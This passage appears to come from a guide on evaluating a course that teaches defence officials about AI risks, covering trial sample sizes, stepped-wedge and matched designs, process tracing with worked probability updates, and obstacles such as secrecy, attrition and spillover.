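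Adjusting for officials' scores on the tests before the course can reduce the number of people the trial needs. If those scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later ones, the number falls by a quarter, from 175 to about 131 in each group. Absences raise the number. If a fifth of the first group does not attend and gains nothing, the average effect falls from 0.30 to 0.24, and the trial needs about 273 people in each group without the adjustment.

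Few providers have taught enough people for the larger designs. A trial of whole cohorts would need 32 cohorts in total, or 768 officials, to detect an effect of 0.3. MIT had taught only five groups by April 2023. The Pentagon scheduled at least 13 sessions between January and May 2024, and at that pace teaching 32 would have taken about a year. It had estimated that its Lead AI group included fewer than 1,000 military personnel, so most of them would have had to take part in the trial unless many civilians did.

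Detecting an effect of 0.5 would take 12 cohorts, fewer than the Pentagon scheduled in those five months. If individuals were assigned by lottery, detecting an effect of 0.3 would take 350 people, or about 15 classes. The Pentagon could therefore have run a useful trial in 2024, while a small firm or a single university would have needed several years or a partner.

### Staggered starts and matched offices

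A department may refuse to assign individuals to the course by lottery but agree to start it in different commands at different times. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) reviewed 12 studies that staggered a programme this way, in random order, until everyone had received it. Six commands, for example, could start the course two months apart, while officials in all six judge a new staff paper every two months.

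*Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* explains that such a trial can be more efficient than an ordinary trial of whole groups, because it also compares each group with itself before and after the intervention starts. The main danger is mistaking changes over time for effects of the course, since officials know more about AI in December than in January even without it. The analysis must therefore compare trained and untrained commands in the same month. Otherwise, the estimated effect of the course will include what officials learned from the news.

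If keen commanders choose to go first, the design is no longer a randomised trial, but the organiser can compare their offices with similar ones that did not send anyone. Suppose the share of approval files containing a tested shutdown plan rose from 20 per cent before the course to 45 per cent afterwards in the trained offices, and from 22 to 37 per cent in the matched offices. The trained offices improved by 25 percentage points and the others by 15, so the estimated effect is 10 points.

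That estimate assumes that both sets of offices would have improved equally without the course. This is more believable if their figures moved in parallel over several earlier quarters. However, the UK Government's *Magenta Book Annex A* (2026) warns that matching works only on characteristics that the evaluator can observe. An office's files show its budget and size but may not show its leader's interest in AI. Officials who have applied for a later session are probably the best match, because they have shown the same interest.

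### Tracing one decision back to the course

An organiser with a single class of 25 would learn very little from even a good comparison. TASO's *How do small n impact evaluations work?*, guidance from a UK centre for evidence on higher education, distinguishes comparing cases from analysing causes within one case. In process tracing, a method of the second kind, the evaluator works backwards from a decision and looks for the evidence each possible cause would have left behind.

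Suppose a general takes the course in March and in July delays deploying an AI agent until the supplier has tested it against hostile documents. The course may have led to this decision, as the organiser claims, but a new rule may instead have required the test, a security officer may have suggested it, the general may have read about the attack on Hugging Face, or the supplier may have been late.

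The evaluator should collect dated documents before interviewing anyone, because people easily revise their memories to fit a known outcome. Interviewers should ask how the decision came about before mentioning the course. Staff who did not attend are useful to interview because they have less reason to be polite about the course.

UK Government guidance describes three tests for the evidence. In a hoop test, the claim fails if the evidence is missing but gains little support if it is present. For example, the organiser's explanation would be very doubtful if the general had left before the lesson on hostile documents. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports the claim, while failing it weakens the claim only slightly. A note in the general's handwriting that applies the course's checklist to this agent would pass this test. A straw in the wind, such as a remark by the general that the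 course was useful, changes the likelihood of the claim only slightly.

The evaluator can express these differences in numbers. Suppose the claim has a 30 per cent chance of being true before anyone finds the note. Such a note would turn up in 40 per cent of cases if the claim were true and in 5 per cent if it were false, so finding it makes the odds eight times better:

(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 0.77

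The claim is now 77 per cent likely. Suppose instead that the only evidence is the general's praise in an interview. If 90 per cent of generals would offer such praise when the claim was true and 60 per cent when it was false, the probability rises only from 30 to 39 per cent. These inputs are judgements, so the evaluator should publish them and show how different inputs would change the result.

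Some evaluations include "critical friends", who argue for the other plausible explanations so that the evaluator does not favour the course. A critical friend could argue that the security officer was responsible and say which emails would prove it. Under the same guidance, evaluators should spend as much time and money on rival causes as on the favoured one.

Organisers can overestimate a course's effect if they choose which decisions to trace by asking participants for success stories. A fairer method is to draw ten decisions at random from a department's log, including both approvals and refusals, before anyone knows which ones the course might explain. Unsound approvals made after the course deserve the same investigation as wise delays.

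Tracing can support a claim that the course contributed to a particular decision, but it cannot be used to estimate the course's average effect. An evaluator who traces ten decisions and finds strong evidence of the course's influence on two would still need a trial to find out how much the course improves decisions overall.

### Obstacles to a fair test

Secrecy need not prevent the evaluation. The staff papers can describe an invented agent on an invented network, and cleared staff can code the real records inside the department and release only totals. Researchers have already scored Canadian intelligence analysts' forecasts. Reluctance to be scored is a harder problem. Friedman notes that US intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted systematic scoring because it could expose analysts to excessive criticism. An organiser can promise each official that nobody else will see their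 score.

A department might also suppress a disappointing result by claiming it is secret. Publishing the evaluation plan in advance and promising to release the main result would make that harder. The UK Government's *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research* makes nine recommendations for openness and allows evaluators to apply them proportionately, so a department can withhold a test paper and still publish the finding.

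Officials change jobs often, so the evaluation should follow the person rather than the post. A general who has moved can still judge a staff paper at three months, although the records from two posts may be hard to compare. If a fifth of the officials cannot be reached, the organiser must recruit about 219 in each group to keep 175. The lottery also no longer guarantees a fair comparison if the busiest generals drop out of one group more than the other.

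Groups make many of the decisions that the course is supposed to improve. Friedman points out that discussion can correct individual errors or make them worse, so better individual judgement might not lead to better group decisions. In an exercise, members of an approval board can write down their own verdicts before they talk, and the organiser can compare these with the board's decision. Each board counts as one observation, so with 24 boards in each arm, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or larger.

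Trained officials will also talk to colleagues on the waiting list, which helps the department but makes the two groups more alike and the effect harder to detect. If the waiting officials pick up a third of the benefit, an effect of 0.3 shrinks to a measured difference of 0.2, and the trial needs 393 people in each group instead of 175. Assigning whole cohorts from separate commands would then be slightly better, since it needs about 375 people in each group if little of the lesson spreads between commands. But members of the same command may resemble each other more than this calculation assumes. If the correlation between them is 0.10, each group needs 576 people.

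The *Magenta Book*'s decision tree favours experiments when the two groups have no contact and the population is stable. Senior officials meet neither condition very well, so a department should probably run a trial and also trace some decisions.

Officials in both groups can learn from public events during the trial. If a trial had begun in June 2026, everyone in it would have heard about the attack on Hugging Face a few weeks later. Anyone comparing officials before and after the course would have mistaken the effect of the news for an effect of the course. Comparing them with officials on the wait-list avoids that error, but the measured effect might still shrink because the waiting officials had learned about shutdown plans from the news. The organiser can prepare for this by including some flaws that are rarely reported in the news, such as a success rate that applies to only one step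 of a job.
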